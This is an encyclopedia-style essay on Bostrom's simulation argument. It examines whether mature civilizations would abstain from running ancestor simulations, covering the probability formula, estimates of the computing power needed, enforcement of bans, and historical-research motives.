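# Whether advanced civilizations or superintelligences would run ancestor simulations

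## What an ancestor simulation is, and what abstaining from them would mean

An ancestor simulation is a computer simulation of the mental history of a whole civilization before it reached technological maturity, detailed enough that the people in it are conscious. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) set out the simulation argument. The argument concerns mature civilizations, those that have most of the technology physical law allows (Bostrom calls them "posthuman"), and what they do with their computers. It ends in three possibilities, at least one of which must be true:

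1. Almost no civilization at our level of development reaches maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilization runs a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

A civilization abstains from ancestor simulations if it is able to run them but doesn't, for whatever reason. One that dies out or stagnates before maturity never gains that ability, so it doesn't count as abstaining. The second possibility is true only if nearly every mature civilization abstains or runs too few simulations to matter.

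### Why at least one must hold

The argument is that if the first two possibilities are false, the third must be true. Suppose that a fair share of civilizations like ours eventually mature, so the first is false, and that a fair share of the mature ones run ancestor simulations in large numbers, so the second is false. A mature civilization has so much computing power that it can run a vast number of simulations with a minute fraction of it, and a civilization that replays its past a thousand times creates a thousand simulated people for every person in its original history. Simulated people would then outnumber everyone else with experiences like ours by a huge margin, which is the third possibility. The 2003 paper gives a formula for the simulated fraction of all such people. In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) found a mathematical gap in the formula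 and fixed it in two ways, both of which keep the three-way conclusion.

To get from "almost everyone like us lives in a simulation" to "we almost certainly do", Bostrom relies on a "bland indifference principle". Someone who knows what fraction of people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and has no evidence about which group they belong to, should take that fraction as their probability of being simulated. He compares this to a stretch of DNA with no visible effects. If a fifth of the population carries it and you have not been tested, you should put your chance of carrying it at one in five. The philosopher Brian Weatherson has questioned this principle, and David Chalmers defends a weak version of it in his *Online Appendices for Reality+*. The dispute matters little for the question of abstention, because the second possibility is a claim about how mature civilizations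 behave, and its truth does not depend on how likely we think it is that we are simulated.

If our descendants ran many ancestor simulations, they would have strong evidence against the first two possibilities in Bostrom's argument, leaving only the third. He concludes that unless we already live in a simulation, our descendants will almost certainly never run ancestor simulations.

Bostrom does not claim to know which of the three possibilities holds. In 2003 he thought it sensible to divide one's credence roughly evenly among them. In *Why Make a Matrix?*, a popular version of the argument, Bostrom (2005) wrote that it was reasonable to assign a probability of about 20 percent to our living in a simulation. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives that hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number, partly because a number would suggest more precision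 than he has. He also says that people who accept the argument often find it obvious which possibility is true but disagree about which, and that many if not all of them are overconfident. The roughly even split reflects a lack of evidence, so it should change if someone produces a good argument about what mature civilizations would want.

### What the simulation has to contain

Bostrom and Kulczycki define an ancestor simulation as a simulation a mature civilization might run of its own history, or of variations on it, with brains modelled finely enough to have conscious experiences. Most of the detail goes into the brains, because the surrounding world needs only enough for the people inside to notice nothing wrong.

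Bostrom supposes that a simulator could leave out the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in highly compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looks through a microscope. In his FAQ, he compares this to computer games, which typically draw only what a player's character can see. Computers inside the simulation are harder to fake because people build them to exploit processes they cannot see and then check the results, so the simulation may have to model each machine down to its individual logic elements. If a simulated person noticed an anomaly, the simulator could edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and run the episode again.

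### The assumption that simulated people would be conscious

Whether such a program would contain conscious people depends on substrate independence, the thesis that a mind can run on many kinds of physical material, such as silicon processors or neurons, so long as the system carries out the right computations. Bostrom assumes a fairly modest version, that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the computational processes of a human brain in fine detail, for instance synapse by synapse. He does not need the stronger claim that anything that behaves like a human is conscious. Under his version, the brain's chemistry may matter a great deal, provided that it affects experience only through those computations.

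Many specialists find this plausible. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters, whose median probability that conscious computer systems are possible in principle was 90 percent. For brain simulations, the median was 88 percent. They warn that their sample probably has too many people who already take digital minds seriously. They also cite a 2020 survey in which a plurality of philosophers of mind, about 36 percent, accepted or leaned toward functionalism about consciousness, which is roughly the view that whether a system has experiences depends on how it is organized, not what it is made of.

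The best-known objection goes back to the philosopher John Searle, and *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (*Unplugging*, 2026) restates it: a perfect simulation of a kidney filters no blood, a simulated storm gets nothing wet, and a simulated mind is likewise no mind. The analogy settles little by itself, since a simulated calculator does add, and the disagreement is over whether experience is more like filtering blood or adding. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that if some physical structure in the brain matters for consciousness, the objector should name it, and a simulation meant to be conscious would then have to include it. If the objection is right, nobody could run an ancestor simulation, so there would be no decision to abstain that needed explaining.

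### The assumption that the computing power would exist

Bostrom estimates how much computation an ancestor simulation would need from how much it would take to simulate the brains in it. One estimate, which scales up from the known workings of the retina, gives about 10^14 operations per second for a human brain. Another, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, gives 10^16 to 10^17. Assuming 100 billion people who each live 50 years, and 30 million seconds in a year, he arrives at 10^33 to 10^36 operations for the entire mental history of humankind.

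He compares this with a computer with the mass of a large planet, which he estimates could perform 10^42 operations per second. On these figures, such a machine could simulate all of human history using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. The 10^42 figure comes from a working manuscript on designs that nobody has built, but it assumes only mechanisms that engineers already understand. The theoretical limits are far higher. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated an upper bound of 5 × 10^50 operations per second for a one-kilogram computer.

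The factors Bostrom lists multiply to between 1.5 × 10^34 and 1.5 × 10^37 operations, more than ten times his printed range. He allows for errors of several orders of magnitude, so this small slip doesn't affect his argument. A more serious worry is that a conscious brain may need a much finer model than he assumed. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates of the processing needed to emulate a human brain at several levels of detail. The table below applies each estimate to the same 100 billion lives, counting one floating-point operation as one operation.

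| Level of detail | Operations per second, one brain | Operations, all human mental history | Time on one planet-sized computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 paper, low estimate | 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^34 | 15 billionths of a second |
| 2003 paper, high estimate | 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^37 | 15 millionths of a second |
| Network of spiking neurons | 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^38 | 150 millionths of a second |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10^22 | 1.5 × 10^42 | 1.5 seconds |
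| Cell chemistry | 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^45 | 25 minutes |

Even at the highest estimate of the computation needed, one machine could simulate the whole of human history in less than half an hour. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* gives a lower estimate, that 10^15 operations per second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. That is a different target, because a program could match human performance without reproducing the internal brain processes that Bostrom's modest form of substrate independence requires.

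None of this is close to feasible with present computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 processors. At roughly 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second per processor, that stock would take about 16,000 years to run the version in the table that needs the fewest operations.

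Chalmers objects that it is fairly arbitrary to treat consciousness and computing power as assumptions while extinction and choice appear in the conclusion. He would list all four together, as reasons why simulated people might be rare. This seems a fair criticism of how the argument is laid out. But anyone asking what mature civilizations would choose has to grant both assumptions first, because otherwise those civilizations would have no choice to make.

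### Three routes to abstention

A mature civilization could fail to run ancestor simulations because nobody in it wants to, because those who want to lack the means, or because something stops those who have both. Bostrom names similar conditions when he writes that future people, if they are anything like present people, would create many simulated worlds given "the technological might and the legal right". Individuals count as well as governments. In the 2003 paper, a civilization counts as simulating if even a few of its members have the interest and resources to run a significant number of simulations, so it does not abstain merely because most of its members find the idea pointless.

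Bostrom admits that a general loss of desire to run ancestor simulations would be a large change from human psychology, since many people alive now would run them if they could. He suggests that superintelligent minds might have little to learn from replaying their past, and might have more efficient ways of getting pleasure. *The Simulation Argument* (Bostrom, 2009), a later reply to a critic, describes the second possibility as a convergence in which almost all mature civilizations lose interest. This is shorthand, because the original paper also allows for people who remain interested but cannot act on it.

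The civilization as a whole has enough computing power by assumption, so those who want to run ancestor simulations could lack the means only because of how that power is distributed. How likely this is depends heavily on how much computing a simulation takes. By the 2003 paper's high estimate, one planet-sized computer could run a billion ancestor simulations in about four hours. Bostrom thinks a single civilization may eventually build millions of such computers, which would let a hobbyist with a tiny share of the total run all billion. If a simulation must model cell chemistry to produce consciousness, the same billion would take one computer nearly 50,000 years, or a million computers about seventeen days. A private enthusiast might well lack that much computing power. It could also be impossible to buy computing power at any price if one ruler or AI system held all of it and had no use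 for simulations.

The remaining way for a civilization to abstain is to prevent its members from running ancestor simulations. Bostrom considers an ethical ban, based on the suffering of the people inside, and points out that it would require both moral agreement and a social structure able to enforce it. If a simulation needed only a tiny part of one machine for a moment, it would be easy to hide, and the authorities would have to supervise private computing very closely.

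Civilizations could abstain for different reasons, and several reasons could apply within one civilization. Most of its members might not want to run ancestor simulations, the few who do might be too poor, and the law might stop those who could afford it. The second possibility requires only that nearly all civilizations abstain, for whatever reason. Bostrom infers that such societies would be very unlike ours in that they would contain no "relatively wealthy independent agents" with the full range of human desires and the freedom to act on them. This assumes that, among enough wealthy and free people, human-like desires will include the desire to run ancestor simulations in large numbers. He supports this assumption by remarking that many people today would like to run them, but he offers no evidence of how many or of what they would give up to do it.

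## How rare simulators would have to be

Only a tiny fraction of mature civilizations would need to run ancestor simulations for simulated people to outnumber everyone else with experiences like ours. The required fraction depends on how many simulations each of those civilizations runs, and Bostrom relates the two in a short formula.

### The formula

The formula describes all civilizations that reach our level of development, and it uses these quantities:

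- f_P is the fraction of those civilizations that reach maturity.
- f_I is the fraction of mature civilizations that run ancestor simulations, or that contain at least some individuals with the interest and resources to run a significant number.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations that each of these simulating civilizations runs.
- H is the average number of people who live in a civilization before it matures.
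- f_sim is the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations.

Take C civilizations at our level. Before maturity, C × H unsimulated people live in them. Of these civilizations, C × f_P mature, and C × f_P × f_I go on to run N_I simulations each. Every simulation replays a whole early history, so it contains about H people, and the total number of simulated people is C × f_P × f_I × N_I × H. Divide that by the number of simulated and unsimulated people together, and both C and H cancel:

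f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

The product f_P f_I N_I is the number of simulated histories for every original one. If it equals 1, half of all people are simulated. To keep the simulated share under 1 percent, the product must be below about 0.01. So if N_I is enormous and most people are not simulated, f_P or f_I must be small enough to keep the product below 1.

Suppose that one civilization in ten matures (f_P = 0.1) and that each simulating civilization runs a billion ancestor simulations (N_I = 10^9). The simulated share then depends on f_I as follows.

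| Share of mature civilizations that simulate (f_I) | Simulated histories per original history | Share of people who are simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 91% |
| 1 in a million | 100 | 99% |

Even if simulators are one in a million, a rate most people would call "close to zero", 99 percent of people are simulated. The second possibility therefore has to be read much more strictly than its wording suggests. *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, which tries to formalize the argument in predicate logic, makes the related complaint that vague terms of magnitude mislead readers and make the conclusion look more impressive than it is.

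Rare simulators could produce many simulated people even if each made only one brief run. At Bostrom's high cost estimate of 10^36 operations per history, one planet-sized computer could simulate a million histories in a second. If every civilization matures (f_P = 1) and one in a million makes one such one-second run, there is one simulated history for every original, and half of all people are simulated. At the corrected cost of 1.5 × 10^37 operations per history, the run would take fifteen seconds.

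Simulators would not have to be as rare if each civilization ran fewer simulations. *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis* (Facal, 2024) quotes a version of the argument by David Chalmers in which one in ten unsimulated populations creates a thousand simulated ones. Simulated people then outnumber unsimulated people by a hundred to one, even though nine in ten unsimulated populations create no simulations. For simulated people to make up less than 1 percent of the total, no more than about one unsimulated population in 100,000 could create a thousand simulated ones.

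### Two doubts about the formula

H cancels only if simulating and non-simulating civilizations have early populations of similar size. Bostrom and Kulczycki repaired this gap in the argument. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, illustrates the problem with two civilizations. One has 10 people before maturity and simulates its history a thousand times, while the other has a billion people and never simulates anyone. The formula gives a simulated share of 500/501, but the actual share is about 1 in 100,000.

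If the civilizations that never simulate had early populations a thousand times larger than those that do, f_I could be about a thousand times higher for the same simulated share. In their first repair, Bostrom and Kulczycki assume that the populations differ by no more than a factor of a million, which they consider safe. If simulating civilizations had 100 billion people before maturity, the others would need more than 100 million billion on average for the assumption to fail. A civilization with a steady population of 20 billion would take about 100 million years to produce that many people, and would probably have died out or matured by then.

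Their second repair compares people at the same point in history, which avoids using population sizes. They rank people by how close their birth was to the invention of the first one-megahertz processor. Each history that gets far enough, simulated or not, contains exactly one person with rank one billion, so someone with that rank can directly compare the number of simulated histories with the number of unsimulated ones.

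The other doubt is about N_I. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard, 2020) points out that simulated civilizations may mature and start using huge amounts of computing power, which the outer computer has to supply. In the paper's model of nested simulations, this limits the simulated population at each level. If one operation inside a simulation takes ten physical operations outside, fewer than a tenth of all people are simulated, no matter how much everyone wants to run simulations.

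That would leave the majority unsimulated even if no civilization abstained from running simulations. But the limit applies only if simulated civilizations develop far enough to make heavy demands on the computer, and an ancestor simulation covers only the period before maturity. Bostrom suggests that simulators could also cap a simulated civilization's computing power, or end the simulation soon after its consumption became excessive. The objection is therefore weak against ancestor simulations as defined here.

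### Individuals and rare breaches

A few individuals are enough to make a civilization count toward f_I, so the size of its population matters. Suppose a mature civilization contains ten billion people who could each run a billion histories, and each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of ever doing so. On average ten of them will, and the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 22,000. For f_I to be as low as one in ten billion, each person's chance would have to be about 1 in 10^20.

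Such low odds are hard to believe unless something removes the desire to run ancestor simulations from almost everyone or stops those who still have it. A ban would require nearly all mature civilizations to develop both the moral agreement and the enforcement that Bostrom describes. Facal accepts this requirement but doubts that civilizations would meet it, since people today use simulations for medicine, weather forecasting, planning and entertainment. These uses are weak evidence about ancestor simulations because none of them needs a conscious population. His other argument, that nobody can guarantee effective enforcement, is harder to answer.

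Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard argue that even infrequent violations of a law or taboo could make the simulated share non-negligible. Their formula replaces the number of simulations with the share of computing power that goes to simulated minds. They imagine a civilization that can exploit a billionth of the computing power physics allows in a piece of matter. A computer with the mass of one human brain could then run 1.4 × 10^25 brains in real time. If every person who ever lived had such a machine, they would have to devote less than one part in 10^27 of the computing power to simulated minds to keep the simulated share below 1 percent. The assumption about technology is generous, however, since the 1.4-kilogram machine would have about a seventh of the power of Bostrom's planet-sized computer.

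Bostrom's more conservative machine, a planet-sized computer, is a better test of how much a breach matters. Suppose that one civilization in ten matures, that all mature civilizations ban ancestor simulations, and that in one mature civilization per million someone evades the ban and uses such a computer for an hour. At 1.5 × 10^37 operations per history, that person can run 240 million histories. This makes 24 simulated histories for every original one, so 96 percent of people are simulated. But if simulating consciousness requires modeling cell chemistry, the same hour is enough for only two complete histories, and the breach barely changes the simulated share.

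A ban only has to keep the average number of illegal histories per civilization low, which is much easier if each history takes a lot of computing. If a history takes almost no computing, a ban that fails in just one of a million civilizations is not enough, because that civilization could run enough histories to raise the average.

### When near-universal abstention is improbable

If there are many mature civilizations and they choose independently, each with the same known chance of simulating, the fraction that simulate will be close to that chance. Nearly universal abstention is then very unlikely unless that chance is tiny. With the numbers in the table, someone who gives each civilization even a one-in-a-thousand chance of simulating should, under these assumptions, reject the second possibility.

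Near-universal abstention is more likely if few civilizations ever mature. If only three do and each has an even chance of abstaining, the chance that all three abstain is one in eight. If only one does, abstention depends on a single decision. An infinite universe would rule out such small numbers, because it could contain infinitely many mature civilizations. For that case, Bostrom suggests defining the simulated fraction as the limit over larger and larger regions of space, but Carlsmith thinks this approach has significant problems.

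Civilizations that have no contact with each other can still make correlated decisions about whether to run ancestor simulations. They may face the same physical facts, discover the same arguments, or have survived the same dangers on the way to maturity. If any of these leads one civilization to abstain, it may lead the others to abstain too. Someone who doesn't know whether such a shared cause exists can reasonably think there is a substantial chance that every civilization abstains.

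Suppose someone has 40 percent credence that a common cause makes all mature civilizations abstain, and 60 percent credence that half of them run simulations, with f_P still at 0.1 and N_I at a billion. Nobody is simulated if all of them abstain, but if half run simulations, there are 50 million simulated histories for every original and nearly everyone is simulated. This person should therefore have 60 percent credence that simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones.

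The formula has to be applied to each case separately before averaging the results. Averaging f_I first gives 0.3, and putting that into the formula gives a simulated share above 99.99 percent. This is a mistake because a large N_I makes simulated people more numerous only in worlds where somebody simulates. Thomas (2021) makes a similar point in *Simulation Expectation* about the usual version of the argument, which is compatible with a one-third credence that we are simulated.

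Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, builds this kind of uncertainty into a model. It compares two hypotheses, that simulations are never run (whether from inability or choice) and that they are, and gives each a prior probability of one half. If the second hypothesis implies N simulated realities and one original, the probability that we live in the original is

1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1))

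With one simulation, the probability that we live in base reality is 75 percent, and as the number of simulations grows, it approaches 50 percent without falling below it. The 50 percent comes entirely from the even prior, which Kipping acknowledges one could challenge. The model also has only one original civilization, so it doesn't address whether many civilizations would all make the same choice. Even odds would be hard to defend for many independent civilizations, but they make more sense if there is only one, or if a single cause determines what they all choose.

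### Whether worlds with more people deserve more weight

The 60 percent answer assumes that the existence of more people like us in one possible world gives us no extra reason to think that world is the actual one. Philosophers disagree about this assumption, and rejecting it can change the result completely.

Thomas argues that we should start from what we would expect if we were not simulated. In his example, if we are unsimulated, there is a 90 percent chance that nobody like us is simulated and a 10 percent chance that there are 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one. We are therefore nine times as likely to be unsimulated in a world without simulations as to be unsimulated in a world with them. But in a world with simulations, we are 100 times as likely to be simulated as not. The three possibilities therefore have relative weights of 9, 1 and 100. The probability of a world without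 simulations is 90 percent if we assume we are unsimulated, but only 9/110, or about 8 percent, without that assumption.

If the 40 percent credence that all civilizations abstain from running ancestor simulations were also conditional on our not being simulated, the same reasoning would reduce it to about one in 75 million.

Carlsmith thinks we can resist this argument. He imagines a world where simulations look prohibitively expensive, the global government has permanently banned them, everyone considers them a moral horror, and an asteroid is about to hit. Expert forecasters still allow a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity will someday run a billion billion ancestor simulations. By Thomas's reasoning, the people in this world should conclude that they are almost certainly simulated. Carlsmith finds that strange, and replies that they need not accept the forecasters' conditional estimate,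 because the forecasters assumed that they were not simulated. If someone starts with a 20 percent credence that most people like us are simulated, one option is to keep that figure and accept a 20 percent chance of being simulated, though Carlsmith doesn't claim to know that this is the right revision.

Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence are relevant to the dispute. The self-indication assumption favors worlds with more observers who have evidence like ours, so it strongly favors worlds full of simulations. The self-sampling assumption favors worlds where such observers make up a larger share of some reference class. Carlsmith notes that this could count against worlds full of simulations, because they also contain mature civilizations, whose own citizens may greatly outnumber the simulated people. But a world where mature civilizations run no simulations also has those citizens,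 and it has even fewer people like us. The self-sampling assumption therefore supports Bostrom's first possibility, that civilizations rarely mature, much more than his second, that mature civilizations rarely run ancestor simulations.

In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, Schwarz rejects an earlier step in the argument, that we should consider ourselves equally likely to be any of the people with our experiences. He gives simulation scenarios very low credence from the outset, as he does other skeptical scenarios. On his view, someone could believe that most people with their experiences are simulated and still be confident of not being one of them, so that confidence would not be evidence that simulators are rare.

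We can't learn what mature civilizations want from any of these rules. Someone who dismisses the possibility that every civilization abstains from running simulations, because worlds with simulations contain more people, is relying on a contested principle about observers. The separate claim that so many civilizations could never agree is wrong if they all share a strong enough reason to abstain.

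### What could make civilizations so uniform

A common cause must do more than stop most civilizations from running ancestor simulations. With the numbers in the table, even if it persuaded 99.9 percent of mature civilizations not to run them, the vast majority of people would still be simulated. It must also work on individuals within those civilizations, or come with some means of controlling them.

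Moral development is one candidate. Facal argues that only cooperative species can build a civilization capable of large simulations, that cooperation requires concern for others, and that this concern tends to spread to more distant groups and eventually to simulated minds. Since all mature civilizations must have cooperated, the same process could have shaped all of them. Facal's evidence is that moral concern on Earth has widened over roughly the last 300 years. But this is the history of one species and at best evidence of a tendency. The explanation would also have to include why concern for simulated people leads to never creating them, when a simulator could give them better lives, and why the last few dissenters comply.

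If people lost interest in running ancestor simulations, no one would need to enforce a ban, but nearly every individual with enough computing power would have to lose interest. Bostrom suggests that mature minds might regard many human desires as silly. Anyone who offers this kind of explanation must also explain why so many separate histories produce minds with the same indifference, and why none of them preserves a few people with older tastes. Substitutes that use fewer resources could also make ancestor simulations rare, since engineering facts are the same everywhere, but only if they satisfied every motive for running one, including a wish to create conscious ancestors for their own sake.

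Self-preservation is more likely to be a universal motive. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* examines the risk that creating ancestor simulations could get the creators' own world shut down, if that world is also a simulation. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* argues that if this fear is justified for one mature civilization, it is justified for all. The paper adds that each would have reason to abstain whatever the others did, unlike countries facing climate change or an arms race, and that surviving to maturity is some evidence of caution. This explains a shared motive without requiring shared morals, but it doesn't explain why no individual would accept the risk on everyone else's behalf, so a civilization might need enforcement here too.

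The dangers civilizations face on the way to maturity might explain the enforcement. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard suggest that as technology gives individuals more destructive power, isolated acts of "murderous insanity" could drive societies extinct. If so, the surviving societies might mainly be those that learned to stop any individual from causing a catastrophe, and they could use the same controls against simulators. But they would need a reason to do so, and stopping someone from building a weapon may be much easier than noticing a few seconds of unauthorized computing. AI systems that held all the power in their civilizations could have both the motive and the control to prevent ancestor simulations, if they converged on goals that ruled them out.

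## Simulating history for research

Advanced civilizations might run ancestor simulations for historical research. A historian with enough computing power could rerun a simulated past under controlled conditions, which is impossible with the real one.

### What a researcher could learn

War broke out in Europe in 1914, but that one outcome does not show whether war was nearly certain that January or had only a one-in-twenty chance. A researcher who could simulate the world from January 1914 thousands of times could count how often war followed. The runs would have to differ slightly, because a deterministic program that starts from the same state always ends in the same state. In one example in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Preston Greene imagines a program that varies both the initial conditions and chance events along the way.

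Greene calls simulations that respect the laws of nature and allow such variation the "holy grail" for many forms of research. They could give probabilistic answers to counterfactual questions, such as how likely war would have been if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo. They could also separate causes from correlations. Suppose that countries that arm heavily go to war more often. Arms might cause wars, or fear of a neighbor might cause both. A simulator could reduce military spending in half of the runs, leave everything else unchanged, and compare how often war follows. Social scientists already use simple simulations this way, including recent ones in which language models simulate the people.

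A simulation's results apply to real history only if simulated people behave as real people would have. In an argument about why simulators might shut a world down, Greene points out that a simulator could make a run irrelevant to the research question by altering physical law so that simulated computers failed, or human psychology so that nobody wanted to build them. Bostrom agrees that if the motive is to learn how unsimulated civilizations develop, a simulation loses value when its history departs from theirs. The people in a research simulation would therefore have to act much like us, though whether they would also have to be conscious is a separate question.

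### How many runs a question takes

One simulation of the First World War would be enough to entertain somebody, Greene writes, but finding out what caused the war would take a very large number. Sampling theory gives an idea of how many. If an outcome has probability p and a researcher makes n independent runs, the share of runs with that outcome will typically miss p by about one standard error (SE), which is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. The number of runs needed for a given standard error is therefore

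n = p(1 − p)/SE²

If an outcome has a 1 percent chance, estimating that chance with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes 0.01 × 0.99/0.001², or 9,900, simulation runs. The outcome would occur in about 99 of them, give or take ten.

Each additional decimal place of precision requires a hundred times as many runs. The table shows how long one planet-sized computer would need for these runs, using two of the earlier estimates of the computation needed to simulate a complete history.

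| Standard error for a 1% outcome | Runs | Time at the 2003 paper's high estimate | Time if cell chemistry matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 99 | 1.5 milliseconds | 41 hours |
| 0.1 points | 9,900 | 0.15 seconds | 172 days |
| 0.01 points | 990,000 | 15 seconds | 47 years |
| 0.001 points | 99 million | 25 minutes | 4,700 years |

Measuring the effect of a cause can take more runs than measuring a single probability. If war follows about half the time, a researcher who wants to know to within 0.1 percentage points how much the archduke's survival changes the probability of war needs about 500,000 runs in which he lives and 500,000 in which he dies. The same million runs can also answer other questions if other events are randomized in each run, such as whether Britain promises early on to fight.

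At some point more runs stop being useful, because they reduce sampling error but don't correct mistakes in the model. If the simulator's picture of 1914 is slightly wrong and this shifts the estimate by half a percentage point, the estimate will still be off by about that much after a billion runs. Researchers can also store and share their results, so a civilization needs to do each study only once. Research could therefore make N_I, the average number of histories each simulating civilization runs, very large, but it would not use all the available computing power.

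If simulating civilizations are common, a few thousand histories each would be enough to make most people simulated. If they are rare, the number of histories each one runs, N_I, matters a great deal. In the earlier example, where each ran a billion histories, only one mature civilization in 10 billion could run simulations if the simulated share of people was to stay at 1 percent. If each runs a single study of 9,900 histories instead, about one in 100,000 could run simulations with the same simulated share.

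A sensible researcher would probably not run complete histories either. A study of the war's causes could start in 1914 and stop ten years later. About 1.8 billion people were alive then, so 9,900 such runs would contain roughly as many years of human life as 36 complete histories. If one mature civilization in 360 did this study and no civilization ever ran any other, simulated people would account for only about 1 percent of all the years lived. A civilization with thousands of historical questions would run far more, but the total would depend on how curious its members are, up to the limit set by its computers.

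Greene suggests that a simulated person should think a research simulation at least as likely as one made for entertainment, because people today seem to use simulations for both. But entertainment could easily produce more simulations, even though research needs a large number of runs. One historian may need 10,000 runs, while a billion people who each want one for fun would produce a billion.

### The actual past and possible pasts

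A simulation that starts in 1914 needs a starting state that includes 1.8 billion people and their memories. Nobody recorded the state of their brains, or most of what they said and did. Even small gaps matter because history is probably chaotic. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) explains that in any chaotic system, nearly identical starting conditions can lead to very different states, so long-term prediction would require infinitely precise knowledge of the start.

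Some unrecorded history may survive in faint traces. *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (2013) examines how much the present state of an evolving system reveals about an earlier one. This information usually decays exponentially and vanishes only in the limit of infinite time. In some special models it never disappears completely, and in others it reaches zero after a finite time. These are simple models of inheritance, and human history may behave differently. Even information that never vanishes can become too faint to use. If half of what remained disappeared every century, only about a millionth would be left after 2,000 years.

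At best, a simulator could produce histories consistent with the surviving records. The crudest method is to run many possible histories and discard those that don't fit, which is unworkable if the records are detailed. With a hundred independent yes-or-no facts, each with an even chance of coming out right, only about one run in 10^30 would match them all. Saving the simulation before each recorded event and retrying until the event comes out correctly takes far less computation. It requires two attempts per fact on average, or about 200 short segments in all. Bostrom proposes this technique for repairing noticeable errors. If the simulated people are conscious, those in the discarded segments are too.

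In a simulation built to match historical records, everything else would be invented. Historians who want to know what a particular medieval farmer believed would learn only what such a farmer might have believed. The simulation would be more useful for estimating how often diplomatic crises lead to war, because that requires only a fair sample of possible pasts. But the estimates would still depend on the simulator's assumptions about unrecorded facts.

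The same distinction comes up in *computational irreducibility challenges the simulation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One commenter argues that nearly all physical phenomena are easy to compute if the simulator picks a path at random whenever a system is chaotic. The original poster replies that this throws information away. Both are right, because a random path gives a possible past, but the simulator would need the missing information to recover the actual one.

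Bostrom and Kulczycki count variations on a civilization's history as ancestor simulations, so the simulation argument requires only that the simulated past be possible. Lost historical data would therefore stop a civilization from running such simulations only if its members were interested solely in the true past.

### Simulation as a means of survival

Researchers could also start from the present and run a simulation forward. White (2015), in *Simulation, self-extinction, and philosophy in the service of human civilization*, argues that a civilization at our stage may need simulations on Bostrom's scale to avoid destroying itself. Dangers such as nuclear war and ecological collapse are political, economic and psychological, and a civilization may not get a second chance if it mishandles them. White proposes testing policies, forms of government and leadership styles on simulated societies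 first. The simulated people would have to be psychologically realistic, or the results would not show how real people would react.

White finds the beginnings of this in existing research. Ron Sun's program CLARION models an individual mind at two levels, one for implicit skills and one for explicit concepts that agents can pass on to each other. Sun used it to study Adam Smith's "invisible hand". In White's account, apparently selfish habits produced apparently prosocial results. Jun Tani builds robots that use neural networks to predict the results of their actions and revise their intentions when the predictions fail. White concedes that each model captures only some aspects of human cognition, but expects researchers to combine them into simulations of whole societies.

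If White is right, civilizations that never learned to simulate societies would mostly be extinct, and nearly all mature ones would have simulated people. This is the opposite of the convergence that the second possibility requires. However, White says that "these are not ancestor simulations", because their purpose is to explore possible futures. The people in them might still have experiences much like ours, since the builders would not yet have reached maturity. But a civilization in danger would lack a mature civilization's computers and would have to use small, simplified models, and it is doubtful that these would contain many conscious people.

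A civilization mature enough to run ancestor simulations would have less practical use for them than one that cannot yet run them. White thinks a mature civilization would learn most from simulating another mature civilization, because that could show it its own possible futures. In explaining why simulators might copy their own laws of physics, Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard expect that for "serious" purposes, such as sociological research and strategic planning, simulators would prefer societies that resemble their own, since the lessons would be easier to apply. This also implies that a mature civilization seeking practical lessons would simulate mature societies. Its main scientific reason to simulate its ancestors would be curiosity about how its history happened and how else it might have gone.

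### Whether a greater intellect would need to run them

Bostrom suggests that ancestor simulations may have "negligible" scientific value to a mature civilization, given its "unfathomable intellectual superiority". This could mean that such a civilization would answer historical questions with fewer resources, or that the questions would no longer interest it.

One reply is that no amount of intelligence can speed up certain calculations. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its state after n steps is to go through all n steps. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most processes that can be simulated step by step are irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye consider the usual definition too strict, because a program might pass through slightly different states and still save no time. They propose a more robust definition and prove that if a process meets it,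 no computation of its nth state can be faster than the simulation itself.

Shortcuts in general also have proven limits. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems a program can solve in a given number of steps cannot be solved in substantially fewer. A universal machine can run any program with little loss of speed. So no trick can greatly accelerate the universal machine, because it would also accelerate every program, including those that the theorem shows cannot be sped up that much.

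But these results do not show that European history is one of the hard cases. They apply to machines that must handle every possible program, and they still allow modest reductions in computation, which could matter in practice. *Prediction* (2010) reports the broader result that a dynamical system chosen at random from all possible ones will almost certainly be irreducible. The systems scientists care about are not chosen at random, though, and *Prediction* also describes how asking only for approximate answers can get around the problem.

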